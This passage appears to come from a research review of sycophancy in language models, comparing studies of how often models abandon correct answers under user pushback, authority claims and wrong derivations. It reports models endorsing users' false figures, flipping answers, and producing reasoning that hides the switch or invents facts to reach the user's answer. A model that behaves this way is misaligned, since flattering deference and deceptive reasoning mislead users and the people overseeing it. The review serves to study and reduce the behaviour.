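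The first column does count hallucinations. In one item, the user insists that a galaxy has exactly 49 billion stars, a figure nobody has established. In others, the object doesn't exist. The correct reply is the same for every model, and most models almost always gave it, but Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the user's number in more than a third of conversations.

Yang and colleagues attribute these differences to guardrails, which are behaviours a developer has trained into a model, such as staying neutral on politics. That is the natural reading, but they infer the training from the models' behaviour and did not examine it directly. A single trait of agreeableness explains the results poorly, because Gemini 3 Flash held firm on policy but gave way on numbers. Developers seem to have trained their models to resist particular kinds of pressure, without that resistance extending to other kinds.

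More reasoning did not reliably reduce how often models endorsed personal choices. It cut Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 44.2% to 25.2%, but GPT-5.6-Luna's stayed near 90%.

### Repetition, authority and argument

The 13 kinds of pressure differed only in an opening sentence. In one, the user repeated the answer with no opening sentence, and in the others the user first added a fallacy, such as a claim of expertise, or an expression of feeling. Across all the questions, the model adopted the user's answer 15.0% of the time after plain repetition, 12.9% after fallacies and 13.2% after emotion. The rate was 15.9% when the user claimed twenty years of study, and lowest, at 9.1%, when the user accused the model of not caring unless it agreed. In 84% of the conversations that ended with the user's answer, the model had adopted it in reply to the user's first push.

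The kind of question mattered far more than the choice of language model or the pressure. Removing it from a statistical model of the results lowered the fit by 0.485, from a total of 0.523, compared with drops of 0.139 for the choice of language model and 0.009 for the pressure. The 0.485 figure depends on the benchmark's mix of questions and would be much smaller for a test made up only of facts, with no personal choices.

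Two other studies found that authority does matter. In most of the cases that Guo and colleagues examined, models switched more often when the new option came from an attending physician or a panel of economists. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six older models questions, then repeated the questions with a wrong suggestion attached. When answering without reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 38% of its right answers if the suggestion was the user's own and 84% if it came from a Stanford professor. The authority in both studies was a third party, whereas users' claims about their own credentials also had no added effect in the FlipFlop experiment. Credentials may therefore have less effect when users claim them for themselves.

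None of the opening sentences gave a real argument. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested the effect of giving one, using probability puzzles that invite a wrong intuition. Adding a bare wrong answer to the prompt reduced accuracy by 11% relative to the original score. Adding a wrong answer with a fallacious explanation written by the researchers reduced it by 7%, and adding a mistaken solution that another language model had produced while trying to solve the puzzle reduced it by 34%.

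The set had only 20 such puzzles, so the figures are rough. But a persuasive mistake is hard to check, so the result fits the uncertainty explanation better than it first appears. It also means that the claim "wording hardly matters" applies only to pushback without a substantive argument, not to a user who pastes in a plausible but wrong derivation from another assistant.

### Reasoning that ends in the user's answer

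In the same puzzles, models with reasoning switched on did not clearly resist the misleading suggestions better. Feng and colleagues found that reasoning usually helped, but not always. The table shows how often models followed the user's wrong suggestion on questions with a known answer.

| | Right at first, no reasoning | Right at first, reasoning | Wrong at first, no reasoning | Wrong at first, reasoning |
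|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 13% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 25% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 61% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 8% | 54% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 73% | 35% |

Every model followed the user more often when its own first answer had been wrong, as the uncertainty explanation predicts, but all of them also dropped some right answers. Reasoning lowered the rates for five of the six models and roughly doubled them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All six models are old, so the pattern across columns matters more than any single rate.

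When a model did follow the user after reasoning, its written reasoning could hide this. In most of these cases on factual questions, the reasoning supported a different answer, or none, and then ended abruptly with the user's. In others, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact on the way to the user's answer. Such an invented fact is a second hallucination that supports the first. The reasoning was similar in length, vocabulary and tone to reasoning written without a user's suggestion, so a reader would get little warning.

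The paper calls such reasoning deceptive, but a slip that happens to lead to the user's answer looks the same in the model's output. The paper's measurements inside three small open models are more informative. They tracked whether each model's internal state favoured its original answer or the user's as it reasoned. In some cases the state shifted from the original answer to the user's, and in others it shifted the opposite way, so reading the suggestion had not settled the outcome.

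### How the two causes combine

Agreeableness alone cannot explain why the same models under the same pressure almost never gave up an easily checked fact, or why two of them stopped giving way on puzzles once they could solve them. Uncertainty alone does not easily explain the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Saadat and Nemzer's test. The model kept nearly all its right answers when the user expressed doubt but gave up most of them when the user flatly contradicted it, although it was equally uncertain about the questions in both cases. A flat contradiction might reasonably sway an unsure listener more than an expression of doubt, but hardly by that much when the user gives no reason and no other answer.

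Training for agreement could still cause models to give way, even though they do so mostly when uncertain. By the formula of Shapira and colleagues, a reward for agreement changes a model's behaviour most where the model was already divided, which is on the questions it finds hard. A model trained to agree could therefore show almost exactly the pattern in the deep puzzles, holding firm where it is sure and deferring where it is not. The experiments with reasoning show that ability protects a model, but they don't explain why a model without the answer sides with the user when it could say that it doesn't know.

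Running the deep puzzles on versions of one model from before and after preference training would separate the causes. If the earlier version deferred just as often on puzzles it could not solve, uncertainty would be enough to explain deference. If it deferred less, the reward for agreement would explain much of the deference, and developers could reduce it without making the model better at puzzles. Shapira and colleagues derive one way to do this, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep training from increasing agreement. This method requires software that can reliably detect such endorsements during training, including implied ones.
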